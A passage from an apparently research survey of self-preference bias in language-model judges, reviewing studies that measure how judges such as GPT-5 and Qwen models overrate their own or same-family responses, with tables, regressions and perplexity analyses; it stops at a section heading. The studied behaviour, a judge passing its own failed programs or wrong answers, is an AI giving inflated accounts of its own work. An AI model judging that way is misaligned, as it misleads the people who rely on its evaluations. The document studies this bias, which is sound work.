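*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.21 among ten open-weight judges, which makes them worth 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of three would be worth about two. The judges shared errors even when they differed in family, prompt style or training seed. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven families were worth only 2.0 to 2.5 independent judges on three datasets that test whether one sentence follows from another. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so stronger panels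 may be less independent.

Shared errors can bias the measurement in either direction. If the panel favours the same features of a response as the judge does, it will overrate the judge's responses too, and the DBG score will be too low. If the panel favours a different style, a fair judge will appear to favour itself. Pombal and colleagues saw the first effect on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. Their reference was a majority vote of five models, including gpt-oss-120B. Measured against that vote, gpt-oss-120B overrated itself no more than it overrated unrelated models. With its own vote removed, it overrated itself 1.26 times as often.

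### Objective rubrics

Pombal and colleagues didn't need a panel in their main experiments because they used rubrics that a program can check. Some came from IFEval, which has 541 prompts with instructions like the "no commas" example. They also took 177 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and turned each of the problems' 5,685 tests into a rubric. The judge reads a program and says whether it would pass the test. Twelve models from five families (Gemma 3, Llama 4, Qwen 3, GPT and Claude 4.5) wrote the responses and judged them.

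Pombal and colleagues calculate a judge's overestimation rate, which is the share of failed rubrics that it wrongly marks as satisfied. They divide the judge's rate on its own responses by its average rate on responses from unrelated model families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

On LiveCodeBench, most judges had ratios significantly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20.15. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. The rates used to calculate the ratios help explain how GPT-5 could have both a high ratio and high accuracy.

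| Judge | Accuracy | Own failed tests it passed | Unrelated models' failed tests it passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 67% | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 |
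| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |

A judge can be very accurate overall but unreliable about its own failures. GPT-5's own programs failed only 337 tests, but as a judge it wrongly marked 128 of these failures as passes. Because it gave about 68,000 verdicts in all, these errors lowered its accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

Another large reason for GPT-5's ratio of 20 is that it rarely passed other models' failures. Claude Haiku passed the same share of its own failed tests, 38%, but its ratio was only 1.71 because it was lenient to every model. The difference between the two rates is easier to compare across judges: 36 percentage points for GPT-5, 20 for Llama 4 Maverick, 17 for gpt-oss-120B and 16 for Claude Haiku. GPT-5 is still the worst by this measure, but its difference is only 1.8 times the next largest, whereas its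 ratio is 3.4 times the next highest.

A very lenient judge can't get a high ratio. On IFEval, Gemma 3 4B approved 96% of the instructions that unrelated models had failed to follow, so its ratio couldn't have exceeded 1.04 even if it had approved all of its own failures. The twelve IFEval ratios were low, between 0.98 and 1.47, and Pombal and colleagues found only two of them statistically significant. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, but it had failed just 32 instructions and wrongly approved 7 of them. The 95% confidence interval for its ratio runs from 0.48 to 2.53.

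Pombal and colleagues also used IFEval to compare judging formats, although they left out GPT-5 and the Claude models to save money. Self-preference was clearly strongest in pairwise comparison. It was about equally strong for rubric checks and single scores, and slightly stronger when the judge checked one rubric at a time rather than all at once. They suggest that a judge can identify its own response more easily when a rival's is beside it, which would fit the recognition tests where models did better on pairs than on single texts. It would also mean that pairwise studies overstate self-preference in other formats.

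### Committees of judges

A common remedy for self-preference is to let several judges vote. Pombal and colleagues formed a committee from the largest judge of each family: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3 235B. On LiveCodeBench, they compared how often the committee passed each member's failed programs with how often it passed those of unrelated models. With the committee, the ratio fell from 20.15 to 4.18 for GPT-5's programs and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet's. It also fell for Gemma and Llama. On IFEval, where there was less bias to remove, none of the reductions was statistically significant.

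GPT-5 has one vote in five and a majority needs three, so when the committee passed a GPT-5 failure, at least two other judges must have passed it too. The judges do share errors. Pombal and colleagues took the tests that every model's program had failed and measured how far the five judges agreed beyond chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.15 on LiveCodeBench and 0.31 on the equivalent IFEval rubrics. Because "fail" was always the right verdict, agreement above chance means that the judges tended to pass the same failures. On IFEval, dropping the rubrics that judges disagreed about most also reduced self-preference.

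The committee's remaining ratio of 4.18 isn't necessarily self-preference, because four of its five members aren't GPT-5. Its ratio for Gemma's failures was 0.41, so it passed those less than half as often as unrelated models' failures. The most likely explanation is that strong models make subtle mistakes that are hard for any judge to spot.

### Errors that the judge and the author share

Subtle mistakes may also explain part of GPT-5's own ratio. Pombal and colleagues measured how hard each program was to judge by the twelve judges' accuracy on it. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests came from programs on which the judges were less than 70% accurate, compared with 19% of Gemma 3 4B's. Among programs of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was 13.7 and 14.7 in two harder bands and 7.4 in an easier one. In the easiest band, where the judges were 80% to 90% accurate, GPT-5 passed none of its own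 roughly 70 failed tests, which is evidence against it approving its own work regardless of content.

They also compared GPT-5 with one rival at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own program as Claude Sonnet's, and 12.3 times as likely as Qwen 3 235B's. These estimates come from 209 and 247 tests, respectively, and have wide confidence intervals, but the lower bounds are well above 1, so test difficulty can't account for the whole effect.

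However, two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. Suppose GPT-5 misreads a problem as excluding the last value of a range. It writes a program that leaves this value out, then repeats the misreading when it judges the program and misses the error. Claude Sonnet's program might fail the same test by running too slowly, which GPT-5 detects. GPT-5 would then pass its own incorrect program and reject Claude's without recognising either author or preferring either style.

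Results within the GPT family fit this explanation. As a judge, gpt-oss-120B passed about 30% of the tests that GPT-5 had failed, but only 20% of those it had failed itself. A preference for its own responses can't explain that pattern, but subtle errors, errors the two models share, or a preference for its own model family could.

The same problem affects the maths and factual results. A judge that gets a question wrong may still judge its wrong answer to be correct when it compares the two responses, and would then vote for that answer whichever model wrote it. The harmful rate counts such a vote as self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues therefore argue that a judge's vote for its own wrong answer is little evidence of self-preference until the same judge has also voted on another model's wrong answer to the same question.

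## Changing the judge or the author while holding quality fixed

Researchers have used two methods to separate a judge's preference for its own writing from mistakes it would accept from any model. They keep the judge and replace its own wrong answer with another model's, or they keep the response and change the judge.

### Replacing the judge's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues start with prompts where the judge's response was worse than a rival's, according to an answer key or an outside model. The judge compares the two responses, once in each order, and they record the average probability it gives to a vote for its own. They then replace the judge's response with one from a third model that was also worse than the rival's, and measure the probability again. For each prompt, the judge's extra support for itself is

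$$\Delta = s(\text{own}, \text{rival}) - s(\text{substitute}, \text{rival})$$

where $s$ is the probability that the judge votes for the first response in the brackets. If several substitutes are available, they average over them. Suppose a judge gives its own wrong answer a 60% chance and gives three other models' wrong answers 45%, 50% and 55%. Its extra support is 10 percentage points. A paired t-test then shows whether the average over all prompts is reliably above zero. Both numbers come from the same prompt, so a prompt that is simply hard to judge raises both and mostly cancels out.

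Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier studies, using 37,448 evaluation pairs from nine datasets. The four include the 2024 study of news summaries by Panickssery and colleagues, as well as those by Chen, Wei and colleagues and by Chen, Wang and colleagues.

Their best-known figure is that subtracting the probability a judge gave to substitutes removed, on average, 89.6% of its probability of voting for its own worse response. Their other percentages are shares of experiments, each of which tested one judge on one dataset. In 44% of experiments, the judge supported its own worse responses no more than it supported the substitutes. In about half, its self-preference was no longer statistically significant.

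The starting figure isn't zero even for an unbiased judge, so the 89.6% doesn't mean that nine-tenths of a real bias vanished. A judge that chooses at random treats its own responses and the substitutes alike, so the control removes 100% of its measured self-preference. Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose choices on AlpacaEval were close to random, had −0.2 points left after the control.

The remainder varied widely between judges. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the average probability of a vote for the judge's own worse response, and the second is the remaining extra support in percentage points.

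| Judge | AlpacaEval (open-ended) | MMLU (factual) | MATH500 (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.4% → −2.3 | 53.9% → 2.8 | 48.1% → −1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% → 4.9 | 52.8% → 10.3 | 49.7% → 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% → 9.2 | 60.0% → 12.9 | 35.7% → −2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% → 11.9 | 67.6% → 17.1 | 49.1% → 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | not tested | 62.0% → 19.3 | 54.1% → 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1% → 6.8 | 35.5% → 0.3 | 32.9% → −4.7 |
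| Llama 3.3 70B | not tested | 65.4% → 23.3 | 21.4% → −3.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% → 22.9 | 33.9% → −5.9 | 40.8% → −1.6 |

On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 62.0% of the time and for other models' wrong answers about 42.7% of the time. Subtracting the second rate as a control removes 69% of the first, but the judge was still 1.45 times as likely to vote for a wrong answer if the answer was its own.

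The control also changes how self-preference appears to vary with model size. Larger Qwen models originally looked less biased on AlpacaEval and more biased on MMLU, but the self-preference that remains after the control rises with size on both benchmarks. The ranking of judges changes too. On code, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest original rates (25.8%) but the highest remainder (10.3 points).

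Results for single opponents show how much apparent self-preference the control can remove. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 99.6% chance of beating correct answers from the very small Llama 3.2 1B. It gave other models' wrong answers an 87.4% chance, so it was mostly rejecting the small model's correct answers, whatever the alternative.

Some of the results that lost significance come from very few prompts, so the test gives little evidence either way about them. For example, Qwen2.5-7B still had a remainder of 9.4 points on MATH500, but there were only 29 suitable problems and the p-value was 0.051.

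### How well the substitutes match

A substitute answer that lost to the same rival may still be worse than the judge's own losing answer. A strong judge fails only on hard questions, perhaps through a subtle error, while a weaker model's answer to the same question may be obviously wrong. The judge would then support its own answer more than the substitute even without favouring itself, and this difference would grow with the judge's size, as it does for Qwen.

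Roytburg and colleagues found that judges and their substitutes had similar overall win rates, with a correlation of 0.85, but this doesn't show that individual answers were equally good. In a stricter check, they kept only the two substitutes closest to the judge in overall accuracy. Averaged over maths, factual questions and code, Qwen2.5-72B's extra support fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points and Qwen2.5-32B's fell from 11.6 to 3.9. These estimates are noisy, and only Qwen2.5-72B's is still more than two standard errors above zero. A difference in ability probably explains part of the remaining support.

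Agreement about the answer could explain another part, since a judge that rates its own wrong answer as correct will support it over a substitute that gives a different one. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by keeping only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Eight of the eleven judges then gave their own answers no extra support. The exceptions were Llama 3.3 70B (13.5 points), Qwen2.5-32B (11.8) and Qwen2.5-72B (7.9). For these three, something about the response other than its final answer must matter, possibly its style or its reasoning.

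Matching quality is harder to check on open-ended tasks. GPT-4 gave its own news summaries a 47% to 49% chance of beating a rival's better ones and gave the substitutes 67% to 70%, so it appeared to disfavour itself. But the substitutes came from the newer models Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B. GPT-5.2 had judged both GPT-4's summaries and the substitutes worse than the rival's, but had not determined which of the two was worse. If the substitutes were better than GPT-4's summaries, a real self-preference could have gone unnoticed.

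The control might also subtract family preference. If a Qwen judge favours all Qwen models, Qwen substitutes get extra support too, and the judge's preference for itself looks smaller. Roytburg and colleagues allowed substitutes from the judge's own family, and when they excluded these substitutes, the average extra support rose from 2.0 to 2.3 points. Family preference would produce a rise like this, but the rise is far too small to explain the large drop from the original rates. The change could still be bigger for one family, because these figures are averages over all judges.

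Roytburg and colleagues give one more argument against self-preference. The judges were about as uncertain when the wrong answer was their own as when it was a substitute's. The researchers measured uncertainty as entropy, which is highest when the vote is evenly split. But entropy is the same at 30% as at 70%, so a judge could give its own wrong answers 70% of the vote and the substitutes 30% and be equally uncertain in both cases.

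### Keeping the response and changing the judge

If several judges read the same response, its quality can't explain why one of them favors it more than the others do. Awuni and colleagues used this to measure family preference. Models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families answered 194 prompts from MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and WildBench, a collection of real user requests. A judge from each family compared the responses for all six pairings of the families in both orders, giving 9,312 judgements (194 prompts × 6 pairings × 2 orders × 4 judges). A response scored 1 if it won in both orders, 0 if it lost in both, and 0.5 if it won once and lost once.

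The Qwen judge gave Qwen's responses an average of 0.620 and the other three families' responses 0.460. This gap of 0.160 probably overstates the judge's bias, because the other three judges also rated Qwen's responses highly, at 0.544. The Qwen judge's average for those responses was only 0.076 higher.

The Yi judge also added 0.076 to Yi's responses, giving them 0.497 when the other judges gave them 0.421. This time, though, the judge looks unbiased on its own scores, because it gave the other families 0.501, a gap of −0.004.

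| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Lift | Gap between families, same judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.057 |

Awuni and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the support that judge $j$ gives to family $c$ into three parts:

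$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

Here $b_c$ is how far family $c$ is above or below average across all judges, and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support it gets from judge $j$. For a family $f$ and its own judge, the gap between families is $\frac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$, which mixes the bias with the family's general strength. The lift is $\frac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$, which excludes that strength. Across the four families, the correlation with strength was 0.95 for the gap and −0.24 for the lift.

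The average lift was 6.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 5.3 to 8.4). The lift was statistically significant for all four families, although Llama's interval ran from 0.7 to 6.0 points.

These lifts are slightly larger than the bias in a single comparison. The scores of the two responses always add up to the same total, so a judge that favours its own family lowers the scores of the others. If every judge gave its own family 5 extra points per comparison, each family would gain 5 points with its own judge and lose an average of 1.7 with each of the other judges, so the lift would be 6.7 points.

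For the same reason, a family can have a lift even if its own judge is neutral. Suppose the Gemma, Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family 6 extra points and the Llama judge gave Llama none. Llama's responses would lose an average of 2 points with the other judges, which would appear as a 2-point lift for Llama. Llama's interval includes 2 points, so the data don't clearly show that the Llama judge favours its family.

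Awuni and colleagues also checked the result against human labels. Two annotators, who didn't know which models had written the responses, agreed on 266 of 400 pairs, and 248 of these had usable verdicts from all four judges. In a logistic regression on those pairs, the log-odds of a judge supporting a response were 0.370 higher (about 45% higher odds) if the response came from the judge's own model family. Adding the human labels to the regression changed the figure to 0.382, so the quality that the annotators saw doesn't explain the preference.

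The design almost guaranteed this result, though. Each response had one judge from its own family and three from other families, so good responses were no more likely than bad ones to have a related judge, and controlling for quality could hardly change the estimate. The labels don't show whether the extra support was a mistake. Finding out would require checking whether judges agree with people less often when one of the responses comes from the judge's own family.

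The average lift was positive in all 72 versions of the analysis, which varied the prompts, the judges' size and the treatment of ties, but it ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. It fell to 3.7 points without the Qwen judge. A rerun with smaller judges at higher numerical precision gave a lift of 6.6 points.

More than half the pairs received contradictory verdicts, which count as ties, so the main estimate is probably too low. On pairs with consistent verdicts, the lift was 21.1 points. But this isn't a corrected estimate, because some judges were consistent much more often than others and so counted for more.

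### Adjusting for human scores

Spiliopoulou and colleagues used human scores instead of a swap. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama 3 and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, which gave 5,364 responses. Three trained annotators rated every response on six qualities, such as helpfulness, conciseness and faithfulness to the source, and the same nine models then judged all the responses. Their regression is

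$$\text{score} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own}] + \lambda_F\,[\text{family}] + \eta_d + \text{error}$$

$S$ is the average human score. $\delta_j$ accounts for judge $j$ being more or less generous than people, $\beta_j$ for it reacting more or less strongly to quality, and $\eta_d$ for which quality is being rated. $\gamma_j$ applies only to the judge's own responses, so it measures self-preference. $\lambda_F$ applies only to responses from other models in the judge's family.

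GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own outputs. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own outputs too low, especially on faithfulness. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured outputs from their own model families, while the Llama and Mistral judges didn't.

The effects were around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0. That is about as large as the difference between GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores, so it could change which of them ranks first.

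This method depends on how well the human scores capture quality. If the annotators miss an error that the judge notices, they may give the same score to two responses that differ in quality. When the judge's own response is usually the correct one, the regression counts its accurate verdicts as self-preference. The strongest models are the most exposed to this problem, and two of them, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were among the judges that appeared biased. The three annotators all gave the same rating 81% of the time, but mostly because high ratings were so common. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.28, where 1 is perfect.

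Several checks support the findings anyway. Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with scores from models outside the judge's family and got similar results. Controlling for length or using other kinds of regression made almost no difference. Removing the weakest models' responses slightly reduced self-preference, but it remained significant for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Newer judges

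Yang and colleagues tested 20 newer models on pairs of responses that GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated as nearly equal, with average scores within 0.25 points of each other out of ten. They counted how often a judge picked its own response in both orders, then subtracted how often it picked a given response in both orders when neither was its own.

Eight judges favoured their own responses, nine favoured those of other models and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own response in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%.

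The baseline can't remove a judge's general preferences, such as one for long responses, though it is meant to. It includes every pair of other models in both roles, so a preference that helps one response hurts the other by the same amount. Whatever the judge's preferences are, the baseline is about half the share of pairs on which the judge picks a consistent winner. If LongCat prefers long responses and also writes them, its preference for length still counts as self-preference. Claude's negative result could likewise mean that it prefers a style it doesn't write in, or that GPT-5-Chat and Gemini overrate Claude's responses.

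To avoid the problem of writing style, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had judges rate models' choices rather than text the models had written. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. All ten then rated every selection on a seven-point scale for originality, coherence and two other qualities. The models' choices were distinctive enough that a simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% for guessing.

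Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, and GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 points higher. But nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections highly, so Chae and colleagues adjusted for how strict each judge was and how well each model's selections did with all the judges. After this adjustment, the average self-preference was 0.003 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06). Awuni and colleagues compared judges in a similar way, but their judges didn't rate their own work.

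That estimate excludes two judges that barely distinguished between selections, with at least 81% of their ratings for each quality falling on two adjacent scores. With them included, the estimate was 0.181. A further analysis of all ten judges allowed each to have its own level of self-preference. It found no significant self-preference on average but large differences between judges, so an average near zero doesn't show that every judge is neutral.

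Chae and colleagues then changed only the stated author. Judges rated a selection 0.43 points higher when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when it attributed the selection to another language model, regardless of who had made it. A judge that otherwise shows no self-preference may therefore favour its own work when told which work is its own.

### Why the estimates differ

The 89.6% reduction is relative and the 6.7-point lift is absolute, so they don't contradict each other. On AlpacaEval, which both studies used, Roytburg and colleagues found remaining effects of 4.9 to 22.9 points for the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges with at least 7 billion parameters. Awuni and colleagues found lifts of 3.4 to 8.4 points for the same three families. The first range covers a judge's own worse responses and the second covers all responses by related models, so they aren't directly comparable.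 Still, both studies found effects of at least a few points on open-ended requests.

The tasks also explain some of the difference. Roytburg and colleagues' control removed an average of 99% of measured self-preference on maths, but 79% on AlpacaEval and 68% on TruthfulQA. Awuni and colleagues used no maths problems or other tasks with an answer key, so they didn't test the kind of task where the control removed nearly all of the self-preference.

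Swapping the judge also rules out a different alternative explanation than swapping the author does. Suppose a Qwen model gives the wrong date for a battle, and the Qwen judge has learned the same wrong date. The Qwen judge will favor the response more than a Llama judge that has learned the right date. Awuni and colleagues would count this as family preference. Roytburg and colleagues wouldn't count it as self-preference if the substitute author's response gave the same wrong date, because the Qwen judge would accept that response too.

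Suppose Qwen's wrong answers are better argued than those of other models. A Qwen judge would support them more than the substitutes, and Roytburg and colleagues would count this as self-preference. The better arguments wouldn't affect the lift that Awuni and colleagues measure, because all the judges would see them.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues found no family preference in their Llama and Mistral judges, but this is easier to reconcile. They used direct scoring, and most responses got nearly full marks, so a bias had little room to show. Llama also had the smallest lift in the study by Awuni and colleagues, and that lift could have come from the other judges.

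Researchers could combine the two swaps by having unrelated judges compare the same wrong answers and substitutes. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62% and the substitutes 43%. If the unrelated judges gave them 55% and 43%, 12 of the 19 points would reflect the answers themselves and 7 would be specific to Qwen as a judge. Using only substitutes with the same final answer would also rule out Qwen's agreement with its own conclusion as an explanation.

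## Whether judges favour text they find easy to predict

A judge may overrate text that it finds easy to predict. This could lead it to favour its own responses, or those of models in its family, without recognising who wrote them.

Under the familiarity hypothesis, a language model acting as a judge overrates text to which it assigns high likelihood. Because it assigns high likelihood to text that resembles its own writing, it would overrate its own responses and those of similar models. If this is the whole explanation, then when two responses are equally predictable to the judge, authorship should not affect their scores.

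### Measuring predictability

A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives each token a probability, based on the prompt and the tokens before it. The average log-probability of a text with $T$ tokens is

$$\ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

and its perplexity is $e^{-\ell}$. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.625 and 0.25. Their average log-probability is −0.69 and the perplexity is 2, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Now replace the last word with a rare synonym that has a probability of 0.016. The average drops to −1.38 and the perplexity rises to about 4, although the sentence means the same thing.

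There is good evidence that a model's own writing is more predictable to it than other text. G. and Lindsey's entropy measurements showed this, and Wataoka and colleagues found that every judge for which they could compute perplexity had lower perplexity on its own text. It is harder to establish that judges then overrate predictable text.

### Early evidence of overrating

Before the work by Wataoka and colleagues, Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, called judges' preference for text they find easy to predict "likelihood bias" and suggested that it might explain self-preference. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B score sentences written from structured data and corrections of ungrammatical sentences. They put the human and judge scores on the same scale, subtracted the human score from the judge's for each text,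 and correlated the difference with the text's log-probability. The correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama on the sentences written from data, and 0.43 and 0.21 on the corrections.

These correlations provide little evidence about whether a judge favours text that resembles its own. GPT-3.5's probabilities weren't available, so Ohi and colleagues used Llama's for both judges. GPT-3.5 still showed the larger bias, but it was overrating text to which Llama assigned high probability. They also didn't divide the log-probability by the text's length, so a preference for short texts could have raised the correlations.

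Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, compared GPT-4's ratings of news summaries with those of human experts. They measured the summaries' perplexity with an older OpenAI model, and the table shows the average for each coherence rating.

| Coherence rating | Perplexity when GPT-4 gave the rating | Perplexity when experts gave the rating |
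|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 |

GPT-4 even tended to give higher ratings to summaries of news articles with lower perplexity. The articles' average perplexity was 8.32 for summaries that GPT-4 rated 2 and 6.51 for those it rated 5. For summaries that the experts rated 2 and 5, the averages were almost equal, at 7.67 and 7.63. If articles with unusual wording were harder to summarise well, the experts' ratings should have shown a similar pattern.

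### Comparing judges with people at equal perplexity

Wataoka and colleagues tested the link to self-preference with human votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare responses from two models. They first measured each judge's self-preference as

$$P(\text{judge picks own} \mid \text{human picks own}) - P(\text{judge picks rival's} \mid \text{human picks rival's})$$

GPT-4 agreed with 1,852 of the 1,960 human votes for its own responses (94.5%), but with only 118 of the 278 votes for a rival's response (42.5%). The difference of 0.520 was the largest among the eight judges. Unlike ILSP, this difference is zero for a judge that picks at random.

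But mistaken human votes can make an accurate judge look biased on this measure. Suppose GPT-4's response is better in 90% of pairs and people vote correctly 90% of the time. Half of the votes for rivals would then be mistakes. A judge that was always right would agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 and 50% of the votes for rivals, so its measured bias would be 0.49.

Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of responses by their difference in perplexity and compared how often the judge and the human voters chose each response. They left out GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 because they couldn't obtain perplexities for them, which left six older open models: Vicuna 7B and 13B, Koala 13B, OASST-Pythia 12B, Dolly v2 12B and StableLM 7B. The two Vicuna models, Koala and OASST-Pythia favoured the lower-perplexity response more strongly than people did. At the same difference in perplexity, these four judges also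 chose their own responses about as often as other models' responses. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that "the essence of the bias lies in perplexity".

The evidence for that conclusion is limited. The test leaves out GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias. Of the four judges that fit the pattern, only Vicuna 13B and Koala had shown significant self-preference, so there was little for perplexity to explain in the other two. OASST-Pythia fits the hypothesis badly. It favoured low-perplexity text, and its own responses were more predictable to it, yet it slightly underrated them, so some other preference must have outweighed familiarity.

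Wataoka and colleagues also tested Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which favoured low-perplexity responses more than people did. The dataset contained no human votes on these models' own responses, so this result doesn't show whether perplexity accounts for their self-preference.

Pombal and colleagues found that some self-preference remained when they compared outputs of similar perplexity. For each of nine open-weight judges, they sorted the outputs it had checked into four equal groups, from most to least predictable for that judge. In the most predictable group, judges passed their own failed programming tests 1.48 times as often as those of unrelated models (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61). The ratio was 1.03 on the medical conversations and 0.94 on the simple instructions, where it didn't differ significantly from 1. The other groups contained too few of the judges' own outputs to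 be informative. But outputs within a group can still differ in perplexity, and the judge's own may be the most predictable of them.

Pombal and colleagues also asked the judges whether they had written each output. On the programming tests, the ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own programs that they recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. This seems to support recognition over familiarity as the explanation, but models tend to claim authorship of text they consider good. So a judge that mistakes a faulty program for a correct one may also be more likely to claim it.

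Chae and colleagues found that average self-preference was near zero with ready-made sentences. This fits an explanation based on wording, but it is also consistent with judges recognising their own style or liking it for some reason other than predictability.

### Likelihood and family preference

Awuni and colleagues tested whether familiarity could explain why judges favoured their own model family. They recorded the probability that each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of each response. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for responses from the judge's family and −1.38 for responses from other families, so a typical token was about twice as probable when a related model had written it.

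They then added likelihood to a regression that predicts a judge's support for a response. The regression already controlled for length, similarity of style, and quality as estimated from the panel's verdicts. They measured likelihood as the response's log-probability minus its opponent's, in standard deviations.

| Regression | Family coefficient | Increase in odds for a related response |
|---|---|---|
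| Without likelihood | 0.299 | 35% |
| With likelihood | 0.116 | 12% |

The coefficient on likelihood was 0.144, so a response had about 15% higher odds of support for each standard deviation of advantage in likelihood. The family coefficient fell by 61% but remained statistically significant.

Awuni and colleagues stress that the 61% doesn't measure how much of the family preference familiarity causes, because something else could produce both likelihood and approval. If a developer trained all its models on examples that restate the question before answering it, the models would learn to write such openings and to find them likely. They might also learn to rate these openings highly, because the examples present them as good answers. Adding likelihood to the regression would then reduce the family coefficient, even if making a text more predictable by some other means had no effect on its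 score.

The percentage also depends on the statistical model. In a logistic regression, adding a variable that helps to predict the verdict can change the coefficients of the other variables even if it is unrelated to those variables. The coefficients usually get larger, so this probably doesn't explain the drop, but it means that the ratio of the two coefficients isn't a proportion of the effect.

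The remaining coefficient of 0.116 may not reflect a second cause. The likelihood measure covers only the opening of each response, and a poor measure of familiarity would leave part of familiarity's effect in the family coefficient. A longer excerpt might raise or lower the 61%.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, faced a similar difficulty in studying judges' preference for English. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judge's own style, then measured perplexity only on the words that carried the answer. For the judge M-Prometheus 14B, the correlation between preference and the difference in perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4. At equal perplexity, the judge still preferred English answers to Chinese ones. They acknowledge that errors in the perplexity measure could make language appear more important than it is.

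### Judges and models that make the same mistakes

A text can be predictable because of its content as well as its wording, for instance when it repeats an error that the judge has also learned. Goel and colleagues calculated the overlap in models' mistakes from their answers to multiple-choice questions. Their measure is

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

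Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models would choose the same option if each sampled from its own probabilities. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would do so if their accuracy were unchanged but their answers were otherwise unrelated. Suppose each question has four options and both models give the right one an average probability of 60%. Unrelated models would agree on the right answer 36% of the time and on a wrong answer about 5% of the time, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.41. If the two models actually agree 60% of the time, their similarity is 0.32. A similarity of zero means they agree only as often as expected from their accuracy.

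Goel and colleagues asked 39 models 8,707 difficult questions, once with answer options and once without. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. Judges tended to pass a larger share of free-text answers from models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84.

Much of that correlation could come from accuracy, because accurate models deserve more passes and also tend to resemble capable judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still statistically significant for all nine judges, ranging from 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B and both Gemma 2 judges. Among the Qwen 2.5 judges, it was 0.60 for the 7B model and 0.42 for the 72B model. The control is imperfect because a model's accuracy may differ between multiple-choice questions and free-text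 answers.

The judge may share the other model's errors, so these results don't show that predictable wording is the reason. An answer that repeats the judge's own error will usually have a high likelihood under the judge, so measuring the likelihood of whole responses can't separate a preference for familiar wording from agreement with the content. Shared answers can't be the whole explanation, though, because three of the eleven judges in the study by Roytburg and colleagues still favoured their own response over a substitute with the same wrong answer.

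### Whether predictable text is better

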